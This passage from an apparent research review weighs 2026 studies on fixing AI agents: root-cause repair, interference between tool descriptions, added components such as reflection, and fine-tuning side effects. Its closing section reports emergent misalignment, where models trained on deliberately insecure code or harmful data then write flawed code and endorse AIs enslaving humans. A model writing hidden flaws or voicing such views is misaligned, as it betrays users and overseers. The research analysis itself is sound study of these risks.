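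*ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for luck in its score. It replaces one action, lets the same agent continue five times, and subtracts the success rate of a placebo that replays the original action at the same step five times. If four of five continuations succeed after the new action and three of five after the original, the score is 20 percentage points, whereas a method without a placebo would report 80%.

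Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalFlow* a higher repair rate than most, 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. They count a step as responsible if any of three proposed replacements turns the failure into a success, and they use no placebo. On three of the four benchmarks, they had a model predict how the run would have ended instead of rerunning the agent. They reran the agent only on the programming tasks, where the repair rate was 41.2%. Asking the model to refine its whole answer repaired 80.3% on those tasks, though with larger edits, so correcting the responsible step was the worse option for a team that mainly wants the task done.

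After a fix, a run can avoid its original error but still fail because of a new one elsewhere. A success rate counts this the same as a fix that didn't work. *CUADebug* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, restarts each run one step before the root cause and separately counts the cases where the agent avoids the original error but makes a new critical one. Separating these cases comes closer to testing whether a fix stays local.

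### The best place depends on the rest of the agent

*Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that finding an error doesn't settle where to correct it. Liao and Liang took failed runs and tried many replacement actions at several steps. They defined a repair's value as its net gain, which is the probability of success after the new action minus the probability after the original one, with the same agent continuing in both cases. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent follows instructions such as fetching and placing objects, they had a planning program that could see everything, including the contents of closed cupboards.

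In 29 of 30 failures selected because some repair was known to help, the best repair was an action suggested by this planner. But its value depended heavily on when the agent took it. The best net gain differed by 0.51 on average across the three steps tested in each run. Making the planner's correction at the earliest step gave a success probability 0.14 lower than choosing the step by testing the agent itself. A correct action may be wasted if the agent soon makes another mistake, or unnecessary if the agent would have recovered anyway.

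The best step therefore changes with the model that continues the run. In one failure, the best repair for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was to go to the fridge at the very start. The larger Qwen2.5-14B already succeeded from there without help, and gained most from the same action at step 20. When Liao and Liang used the larger model's runs to choose repairs for the smaller one, on failures not selected in this way, the choice lowered the success probability by 0.25. Twenty test runs of the larger model per repair were no more useful for choosing than two of the smaller model's own. The loss was much smaller in a simulated online store (0.07 in reward) and on a newer version of tau-bench (0.03), where even the best selection method beat a random choice by only 0.10.

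Reading the log was a poor substitute for running the agent. In ALFWorld, a reasoning model that picked the repair from the log lost 0.53 in success probability. When told what was in the closed containers, it found the right action but chose the best step in only 47% of runs, and still lost 0.19. Accepting any repair that worked in two of three reruns, a rule similar to the one in *DoVer*, also did badly because it doesn't rank the repairs it accepts.

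These results are consistent with a version of Yoon and Kim's claim that leaves out the linguistic contract. How much a correction helps depends on what the later steps do with it, and a diagnosis that only locates the error doesn't cover this. Such a diagnosis also leaves out timing. *PIVOT* (2026) found that in failed travel plans, errors became impossible to undo before they became visible. In the 20 runs where its test could locate the point of no return, that point was the last step in only 2 and somewhere in the middle in 14. A checker that reads the finished plan would catch such an error too late to repair it.

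Some failures can't be fixed in any single place. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of messages between agents that must change together for a task to succeed. In a pilot with four agents and 24 cases, replaying one changed message at a time missed the repairs that required changing more than one. The pilot is small, but like Chen and colleagues' two-module task, it illustrates why a failed fix doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong.

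A correct answer about where to intervene can stop being correct after the agent is trained further. Liao and Liang trained the 7B agent for one round on repairs they had verified, then used the new version to choose repairs for the old one. This lowered the old agent's success probability by 0.55 to 0.60, more than twice the loss from using the larger model. The trained agent could succeed after repairs that left the old agent stuck, so its runs were little help in telling good repairs from bad ones.

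## Does changing one tool alter how the agent uses the others?

A tool is usually ordinary code, so a programmer can rewrite it and check that the other tools still return the same results. But the model chooses between tools by reading their names, descriptions and input formats, which are all in the context window together, and it never reads the code. A better description for one tool can therefore lead the model to use the others less.

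Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that each offer a set of tools. A server's developers usually write its tool descriptions without knowing what other tools an agent will have. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. Across the 1,470 servers it surveyed, 775 tools had names that collided with those of other tools, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search".

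Microsoft illustrates the problem with an agent that can already reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, through a web browser and a command line. Adding a GitHub server gives it a third way to do the same work. The agent has to choose among the three each time, and it may lose track of its progress, because switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them on the command line.

### Two overlapping search tools

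Suppose the shop assistant has a catalog search, a help-page search and the order lookup. The agent rarely searches the help pages, so someone adds "The best source for questions about products, care, delivery and returns." to that tool's description, which previously said only "Searches the help pages." The team runs the same 100 messages before and after the edit and records which tool the agent calls first for each message. The numbers in this example are invented.

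| First tool called | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Help-page search | 20 | 38 |
| Catalog search | 45 | 29 |
| Order lookup | 25 | 24 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

Each message has only one first call, so the 18 messages that the help-page search gained previously went elsewhere, mostly to the catalog search. This is competition between similar tools. The team wanted some of this shift, since questions about cleaning a kettle belong in the help pages. But if six of the messages asked whether a product was in stock, which only the catalog can answer, the edit also caused six regressions. A designer could foresee this by reading the two descriptions side by side.

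If use of the order lookup fell from 25 to 15, that would be more worrying. The new description has nothing to do with finding an order, so nobody would think to test for this. Changes in the use of unrelated tools are the stronger evidence against locality.

### Editing one description

When several tools do the same job, rewriting one tool's description can make an agent use the others much less. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled ten groups of five equivalent MCP servers and rewrote the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, then chose a server for each of 1,000 requests. It picked the rewritten one 72% of the time and each of the others 7% of the time on average.

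The paper compares the 72% with a baseline of 20%, the share each server would get if the model chose at random. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the model picked these servers before the rewrite. Those earlier shares would have averaged about 20% if the researchers selected the servers at random, but could have been higher or lower if they selected them deliberately. The experiment included no unrelated tools, so it shows only competition among related ones.

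In a working product, rewriting one skill's description had little effect on skill selection on average. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, studied a Microsoft agent for group chats that chooses among nine skills, such as web search and calendar scheduling. They had a model rewrite one skill's description at a time, leaving the other eight unchanged. They measured skill selection with F1, a score that falls when the agent misses a skill it needs or picks one it doesn't. On 372 test cases, the agent scored 79.4% with the original descriptions. After a single rewrite, it scored between 76.9% (calendar) and 81.0% (web search), and the average change was about 0.1 percentage points.

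Scores typically varied by about 0.8 points between repeated runs, so many of these changes could be noise, though the calendar's 2.5-point drop is large for noise. This is only mild evidence for locality, because the score covers all nine skills together and one skill could have gained what another lost. Zhou and colleagues came close to a direct test when they switched each skill off and scored the agent on the cases that didn't need it. Scoring those same cases with the skill on would have measured its spillover, but their skill-on score covers the full set of cases.

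They also tried rewriting the description of a tool's closest rival at the same time. On ToolBench, which has about 16,000 tools, this made almost no difference (gains of 4.54 points with the rival's rewrite and 4.51 without). Zhou and colleagues argue that no rewrite can separate skills whose purposes truly overlap, such as a search for people and a search of company knowledge that includes people. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They report that the rewritten descriptions of the two skills with this problem failed to beat the human-written ones, but their results table shows both slightly ahead, by 1.6 and 0.3 points.

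### Rewriting all the descriptions at once

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. Over half did not clearly state what the tool was for. The researchers had models rewrite the descriptions to add guidelines, limitations, examples and explanations of the inputs, then tested four agents on 231 tasks in six subjects.

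| Model | Tasks solved, before and after | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2%, 29.4% | 5.2, 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9%, 26.0% | 7.8, 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7%, 25.3% | 7.3, 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6%, 21.2% | 9.5, 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject, which is the paper's regression rate of 16.67%. Three of those combinations lost one task each, and the fourth, GLM-4.5 on web searching, lost 5 of 55. But a combination with no overall change could still have lost some tasks and gained others.

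For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" figures from an earlier paper because repeating those runs would have cost too much. They ran both versions only with Qwen3-Next. Its improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and its average number of steps fell, although about three quarters of the tasks took more steps. The large rise in steps may therefore be partly due to differences between the two teams' setups. Qwen3-Next may also have taken fewer steps on average because it received shorter descriptions to fit its smaller context window.

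The study supports rewriting bad descriptions, but every description changed at once, so it can't separate competition from effects on unrelated tools. The same is true of *JTPRO* (2026), a method that rewrites tool descriptions and the agent's prompt jointly. With 1,000 tools, it raised o3-mini's share of correctly handled requests by 13.2 percentage points, mainly because the model confused fewer tools.

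### Adding tools and skills

A new tool may compete with existing ones, and it adds text to the context window. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tests these effects separately with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When none of the skills resembled one another, the models chose correctly every time, even from a library of 20. Adding one similar competitor for each skill reduced accuracy by 7–30%. Replacing unique skills with similar pairs, while keeping the total at 20, reduced accuracy by 18–30%. At this size, then, competition caused the errors, and unrelated skills did not measurably harm selection.

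Larger libraries tend to contain more near-duplicates. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports the same study's results for libraries that mix similar and dissimilar skills. Accuracy was about 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The library size at which selection starts to get worse depends heavily on the model. *SkillCoach* (2026) added real skills that the task didn't need until selection quality fell by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took about 26 added skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 194 for another model.

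Unrelated skills can still reduce how often an agent uses the right one. *Skill-Use* (2026) filled libraries with randomly chosen skills. Use of the right skill fell mainly between one skill and ten, and adding more made little difference. In most failures with larger libraries, the model opened no skill, not the wrong one, as it would have if the skills were competing. Part of the drop may come from the unusual starting point, since having only one skill installed hints that the task calls for it.

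In Yan and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, adding an unrelated skill reduced use of the original skill, but by much less than adding a similar one did. Spillover therefore seems to occur even between unrelated skills, though it doesn't always harm the work.

The most thorough evidence for recent models comes from *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and settings. The tasks stayed the same while the number of visible tools rose from 8 to 128. Each added tool was a near-copy of a needed one, differing only in a detail such as the region it covered, and the prompt explained how to recognize the right one. Success fell by 17.5 points when all the tools stayed visible, and by 12.3 points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6) when the program hid the unneeded ones after the agent's first correct call.

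Most of this loss came from truncated responses, not from competition between tools. The program cut off any response at 1,024 tokens, and for some models that limit included the private reasoning that precedes an answer. With 128 tools, many more responses hit the limit, often before the model had chosen a tool. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold for the six configurations with the most truncation, the average loss in those configurations fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the eight configurations that never hit the limit, the larger menu changed the success rate by less than three points in either direction.

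Current models can evidently choose well from 128 tools if their token allowance is large enough. The tools interfered with one another mainly by sharing that allowance, much as telephone features interfered by sharing a voice channel. A team that sees performance fall after adding tools should check such limits before rewriting any tool descriptions. Neither of the two prompt repairs that Xu and colleagues tried helped.

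In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), agents diagnosed software faults using a server that supplies logs. They also had two unrelated servers, for team chat and project planning. Removing the unrelated servers did not significantly change accuracy for GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This favors locality, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect because it had only 25 tasks, of which GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 with all the tools present.

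Adding a tool can also improve how an agent uses the existing ones. In an example from *AT-AT* (2026), a telephone company's agent looked up a customer, found three lines on the account and sometimes examined the wrong one. The agent was then given a tool that finds a line directly from its phone number. On one task, it no longer needed two exploratory lookups and a question to the customer. On another, it found the right line in all five trials, while the agent without the tool had stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30. An agent with that error rate would get five in a row right about a quarter of the time, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in lookups.

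### Tools that change answers without a call

The clearest evidence that a tool can affect an agent's behavior without competing with other tools comes from agents with only one tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions that needed no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Accuracy was 98.2% without a tool and fell to 63.5% when the models had one that covered the same subject but didn't help answer the question, such as a lookup for astronomical data.

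| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite lost three quarters of its answers even though it hardly ever called the tool. It could name an anemometer before it had a weather tool, but afterwards it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. A team that checked only whether the agent avoided unnecessary calls would have rated Flash-Lite highly.

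The tools were related to the questions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect an unrelated tool would have. Paturi and colleagues note that losses were largest when the tool's function was closest to the question, such as a tool for definite integrals given with questions about indefinite ones. But losses were smallest on questions about units of measurement, even though those came with a unit converter. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and two were almost unaffected, so newer models may no longer behave this way.

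Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but it also made models use the tool less on some questions that needed it.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a similar effect in two small models that answer questions about images. When the models were shown the definition of a tool for enlarging part of the image but forbidden to use it, accuracy fell by 5.8 points in the first and 13.0 in the second. The ban itself may have caused some of the drop. When the second model was allowed to use the tool, it scored 8.2 points higher than it had with no tool.

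### Loading tools only when needed

Tool definitions can take up a lot of the context window. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request. One remedy is to load definitions only when the agent needs them. Xu and colleagues found a smaller loss when the menu of tools narrowed after the first correct call, which suggests that this helps, but their program used the answer key to decide which tools to keep.

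A real agent has to search for its tools, and the search can miss ones it needs. Xu and colleagues also had a program pick 16 tools from a catalog of 2,048 and show the model only those. When the program matched words in the request against all the descriptions, its shortlist contained every required tool only 19.4% of the time. Choosing a service first, and then a tool within it, raised this to 77.8%. When tools are loaded on demand, a new tool whose description matches the request well can therefore push an old one off the shortlist before the model sees either.

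Skills already load partly on demand, but their short descriptions still compete with one another, so larger skill libraries cause problems even when the skills' full contents stay out of the context window.

Switching to on-demand loading also changes which tool descriptions work well. Zhou and colleagues tested descriptions tuned for a fixed list of tools in an agent that searches a large catalog. Those descriptions produced a gain of 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 points for descriptions tuned for searching. Descriptions that a model wrote without feedback improved tool selection in the searching agent but made it worse with the fixed list. A team that changes how its agent loads tools may therefore have to revise descriptions it had already corrected.

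## Does adding a corrective component help whatever else the agent contains?

A team can also add a new module to catch or prevent the mistake, leaving the existing ones unchanged. Common choices are a reflection step, where the model reviews its work, and a planner, which sets out the steps before the agent acts. The shop could tell its model to check each refund against the policy before replying. The new text shares a context window with the old modules and may repeat or contradict them, so adding a module may not be safer than editing one that already works.

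In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested such additions by building 32 versions of an agent, one for each possible combination of five components. Each component is a short block of text in the system prompt.

| Component | What the text tells the model |
|---|---|
| Planning | Work out what information is missing and how best to find it |
| Tool use | How to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer |
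| Memory | Keep track of facts, searches and gaps |
| Structured reasoning | Write down the evidence, the gaps, the reasoning and the next step |
| Reflection | After each result, ask whether it helped and whether to search differently |

These names come from the body of the paper and match its prompts. The abstract instead lists "self-reflection" and "retrieval" as the last two components, so a reader who sees only the abstract will misidentify which components interact.

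The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which could take at most four steps per question. Liu used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The HotpotQA score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match the correct one.

On HotpotQA, the agent with only tools scored 0.233 and the agent with all five components scored 0.177, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. On GSM8K, an agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems, while the agent with all five components solved 24%. Liu calls this cross-component interference, which occurs whenever adding a component lowers the score. Adding the other four components to the tools-only agent lowered its HotpotQA score by 24%. Liu reports this gap as 32%, measured against the lower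 score.

Liu also reports that in every setting some smaller set did at least as well as all five components. This is weak evidence, because if all 32 versions were equally good, the full one would come first only one time in 32. The 43% is the best of many results from a single seed, so it is probably too high. The HotpotQA result is firmer, because tools alone won in eight of the ten seeds and the difference stays significant without the seed in which Liu first found it (p = 0.046).

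### Working out an interaction

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. Most studies of agents instead use one-at-a-time ablation. With five components, ablation needs only six versions, but it measures each component's effect only when the other four are present. A full factorial design needs 2⁵ = 32 versions and also shows how that effect depends on which other components are present.

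Reflection and structured reasoning illustrate this. These are the ten-seed averages on HotpotQA:

| The agent already has | Without reflection | With reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.193 | −0.040 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 | +0.005 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

0.005 − (−0.040) = 0.045

Structured reasoning alone lowers the score by 0.018 and reflection alone lowers it by 0.040. If these effects simply added up, the agent with both would score 0.175, but it scored 0.220. The difference, 0.045, is the interaction. This is a numerical example of the telephone engineers' feature interaction, although here the combination does better than its parts suggest. The spread across seeds gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.022, if the four averages are treated as independent. That puts it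 about two standard errors from zero, on the border of statistical significance.

In the single seed that Liu used for all 32 versions, the same four scores were 0.284 with tools, 0.217 with reasoning added, 0.212 with reflection added and 0.271 with both added. Reflection lowered the score by 0.072 without reasoning and raised it by 0.054 with reasoning, so the interaction between the two was 0.126, nearly three times the ten-seed figure.

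Liu's tables allow the same comparison for reflection in five different agents:

| Reflection added to | Effect in one seed | Average effect over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.072 | −0.040 |
| Tools, memory | +0.024 | −0.034 |
| Tools, reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| Tools, reasoning, planning | +0.107 | −0.011 |
| Tools, reasoning, planning, memory | 0.000 | −0.004 |

Reflection did not clearly help any of the five agents. It lowered performance by 0.03 to 0.04 in the agents without structured reasoning and made almost no difference in those with it, perhaps because the two blocks prompt much the same behavior. In the agent with both a planner and structured reasoning, reflection looked like an excellent fix on one seed but had no useful effect over ten.

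### Can a team judge each component separately?

The paper supports two answers that are hard to reconcile. The first comes from an additive model, which predicts the score of any version from a constant and one fixed weight per component:

score = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Each s is 1 if its component is present and 0 if it is absent. This additive model explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raises this to 93.7%. But when Liu predicted each version's score from the other 31, the additive model explained 87.2% of the variance and the pairwise model only 74.8%. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently.

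Later in the paper, however, Liu argues that no ranking of components can be reliable in general, because a component that harms one agent may help another. In the leading example, structured reasoning lowers performance by 0.068 when added to tools, but raises it by 0.094 when added to planning, tools and reflection.

Most of the 91.6% comes from whether the agent has tools, which accounts for about 86% of the variance by itself. Versions with tools averaged 0.204 and versions without them 0.043, partly because, as Liu acknowledges, the tool block contains the command for submitting an answer. A team deciding whether to add reflection would keep that command either way, and among the 16 versions with tools, an additive model explains only about 37% of the variance.

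The rest could be interactions or noise. The single-seed scores of those 16 versions have a standard deviation of 0.040. When Liu reran versions with ten seeds, each version's scores had a standard deviation between 0.027 and 0.049. Chance alone could therefore produce about as much variation as the 16 versions show.

The sign reversals come from the same noisy scores. In the leading example, the gain of 0.094 depends on a score of 0.254 for planning, tools, reasoning and reflection together. Over ten seeds, that combination averaged 0.170, the lowest in Liu's table. Liu made 325 comparisons of a component's effect in a smaller and a larger set, and in 56.3% of them the component did better in the larger set. The interval for that share (43% to 66%) includes one half, and none of the 20 most extreme cases is significant after correction for the number of tests. A milder reversal does appear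 in the ten-seed averages, where structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.018 with tools alone and raises it by 0.027 when reflection is present.

The 32 scores are enough to establish that tools matter most, because each component's average effect compares 16 versions with 16 others. They also suggest that planning was harmful on average, with a Shapley value of −0.029 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003). But there are too few scores to determine which pairs of components interact. The pairwise model has 16 parameters for 32 scores, so it easily fits noise. Its poor predictions reflect the small size of the experiment and don't rule out interactions.

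Part of the conflict comes from the definition of interference. A planner that lowered every agent's score by 0.03 would count as interfering, even though its effect would be the same regardless of the other components and an additive model would describe it exactly.

Liu also warns against adding components one at a time and keeping those that help. Liu claims that on GSM8K this method would stop at tools alone, which solves 22% of problems, because every single addition makes the agent worse. But the paper's own table shows 33% for tools with reflection, and adding structured reasoning to that pair gives the best result, 43%, so the stepwise method would have worked. Reflection also helped on this task, at least in one seed, but it hurt the same tools-only agent on HotpotQA.

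Even for one task, a result about "reflection" depends partly on how the prompt is worded. Liu rewrote the prompts in three equivalent ways. Tools alone beat all five components each time, by 3% to 20%, but the rankings of six agent versions correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49 between wordings.

The cause of the interference is unknown. Liu tried to rule out prompt length by replacing components with meaningless padding, but the padded agents scored only 0.02 to 0.03. Agents without tools typically score that low, so the padding had probably replaced the tool block too. A better test would add padding to an agent that kept its tools. Another possible cause is that the agent could write no more than 256 tokens per step. A model that uses them on planning and reflection may have too few left to act. Xu and colleagues found that a limit of this kind caused most of the losses from large tool menus.

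### Do stronger models escape the problem?

Liu reports that the gap between the best set of components and all five shrinks from 32% with Llama 3.1 8B to 19% with Llama 3.1 70B and to less than 1% with the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop from 8B to 70B is mostly due to the larger model's higher scores, which make a similar gap a smaller percentage. On the one seed run with both models, the gap was 0.074 with 8B and 0.069 with 70B. The 70B gap is also not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

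Something else did change. With the 8B model, all 15 ways of adding components to tools lowered the score in that seed. With the 70B model, 14 of the 15 raised it. Reflection added to tools alone went from costing 0.072 to gaining 0.072. With Haiku, the eight versions tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the additions neither helped nor harmed. (The paper also reports that memory cost one Haiku version 5%, which doesn't fit that range.)

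It would be tempting to conclude that weak models should get few components and strong ones can have more. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found nearly the opposite for planning. Their planner is a tool with which the model keeps a written plan that the scaffold shows it at every turn. These are the results on 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified:

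| Model | Solved without planning | Solved with planning | Cost per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02, $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25, $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31, $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65, $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain from planning is statistically significant. Without a plan, that model ended 68.6% of its runs before editing any file, compared with 27.8% when it had one. The two strongest models succeeded about as often with or without a plan, but planning made their runs cheaper, largely by cutting repeated checks after an edit.

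Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with Liu. Fan and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps, and a plan helps more with a long repair than with a question the agent must answer in four steps. The two planners also have little in common besides the name. Capability therefore matters, but a team can't predict from it whether a component will help or hurt.

### Corrections based on outside information

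In Liu's reflection block, a model judges its own progress. A component that checks the work against something outside the model can be much more dependable. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent that translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested every combination of three components, each switched on or off: feedback from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and a draft from a specialized model. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and a judge found that it had the right meaning.

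| The agent also has | Faithful without compiler feedback | Faithful with compiler feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.75% | 61.25% | 41.5 |
| Draft | 24.5% | 58.75% | 34.25 |
| Search | 33.0% | 62.0% | 29.0 |
| Draft and search | 36.0% | 60.5% | 24.5 |

Compiler feedback helped whatever else this agent contained, but it helped less as other components were added, because their functions partly overlapped. Search added 12.4 points without the compiler and 1.2 with it, so its average effect of 6.8 points is not a good estimate for either case. The draft added 3.9 points without the compiler and subtracted 2.0 with it. That drop could easily be chance, but these results give a team with a compiler no reason to include the draft.

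Reflection also worked better where the agent could observe the effects of its actions. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined different reasoning, memory and reflection modules in agents that act in simulated worlds. One agent was a delivery courier, run on GPT-5 mini and scored by hourly profit. Adding reflection raised profits in the combinations they selected, and raised them most where the reasoning and memory modules worked badly together. In a run with another model, the courier kept failing to pack a bag until reflection led it to inspect the contents and correct the command.

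The benefit of better memory depended more on the agent's other components. Replacing a simple memory with one that also stores summaries and lessons raised profit from 8.54 to 30.67 with one reasoning method and from 6.18 to 26.78 with another, but the effect was weaker with a third. These figures are averages of only three runs. Liu's single-seed results are a reason for caution about the exact values, though the two largest gains are hard to dismiss.

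The right correction also depends on what usually goes wrong. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) added components to Claude Code to help it write input files for scientific software. One was a check that prevents the agent from stopping while its files are missing or invalid. The check helped most with OpenFOAM, a fluid simulator for which the agent tended to omit required files. With LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, the files were usually complete but contained wrong values, so memory and search were more useful.

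An outside check can also stop a bad result without making the agent any better at its task. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested seven versions of a customer-service agent on retail tasks with six models. These are the results for five of them:

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Wrong results accepted as complete | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
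| With a prewritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| With evaluation and repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | $0.027 |
| With a final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Full version | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

The verifier, a second call to the same model, reads the last few messages and accepts or rejects the result. It rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. But it acts only after the agent has finished, so rejecting a result does not reverse a refund the agent should not have issued.

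The full version combines the plan that did so well alone with repair, memory, tool controls and the verifier, but its success rate was 12 points lower than the plan's alone. The extra components may have canceled the plan's benefit, but the full version had only 142 runs against the plan's 237, and the two sets of runs aren't matched. Chance also matters, because the verifier can't change whether a task succeeds, yet on the riskier tasks, matched by model and task, its runs succeeded 6.6 points more often than the minimal agent's. A matched comparison gives firmer evidence for the plan itself, which did 7.2 points better than the same number of shuffled words from the store's policy (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4).

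### Evidence from frontier agents

Liu's strongest effects come from small, older models, and studies of newer models have mixed results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks. The model passed 35 or 36 tasks in the control runs and between 34 and 37 in every setting, even without the file-editing tools or the shell. It could evidently work around losing either. But with 45 tasks, an effect of several points could go unnoticed.

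Scaffolds can still matter for the latest models. In *RIFT* (2026), agents rebuild interactive three-dimensional scenes in code. Moving GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's Codex scaffold to Claude Code raised its average score on 30 tasks from 39.71 to 43.82. *RIFT* attributes the gain to structured tools and frequent checks, but the whole scaffold changed at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the checks.

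In some ablations, every component helps. *YouRA* (2026) describes a research agent with four removable components, one of which uses reflection to redesign failed work. Removing any of them lowered the agent's scores over ten tasks with three Claude models, and all four losses remained significant after correction. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) reports similar losses with GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing communication between components reduced the score from 97.0 to 94.2 on SWE-bench and from 31.0 to 23.5 on a code-restructuring test.

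These results count against a general rule that fewer components are better. They don't establish that reflection would help a different agent, because the developers designed each component to work with the others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an ablation result depends on the configuration from which the component was removed. It still says that a series of one-component comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about what a component contributes, and it recommends factorial experiments only for teams with the resources to run them.

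A design that tests fewer combinations may make such experiments more common. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) plans to test five additions to a coding agent, including a planning mode, a to-do list and sub-agents, in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The researchers choose the 16 so that no single-component or pairwise effect is confused with another. Testing only half the combinations depends on assuming that interactions among three or more components are negligible. Sixteen combinations are exactly enough to estimate a baseline, five single-component effects and ten pairwise interactions, so the experiment will need repeated runs to tell those interactions from noise.

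## What happens when the fix is made by training?

A team can also fix an agent by fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the desired behavior. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its main model on several thousand correct refund decisions. The prompts stay the same, so reading them won't reveal side effects. The change can spread in three ways. First, if the same model also writes the memory notes, the new weights (the model's parameters) apply there too. Second, refusing a refund and refusing a discount may depend on the same activity inside the model, so training one can shift the other. Third, if the shop trains the router and the main model together, rewarding both when the customer is satisfied, each may change how it does its job even though they share no weights.

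### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence on shared weights comes from training on bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

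The effect is less common than these figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the 20% comes from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment with 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models were significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three more were in one run. All 12 were significantly more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, but many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so that result partly reflects what the training taught directly.

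Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such overlap in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, drops test questions on the same subject as the training data and scores eight behaviors separately, including deception and discrimination. It divides each change by the largest possible increase, so a rise in deceptive answers from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 (40 points out of a possible 80). Across 13 harmful datasets, the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

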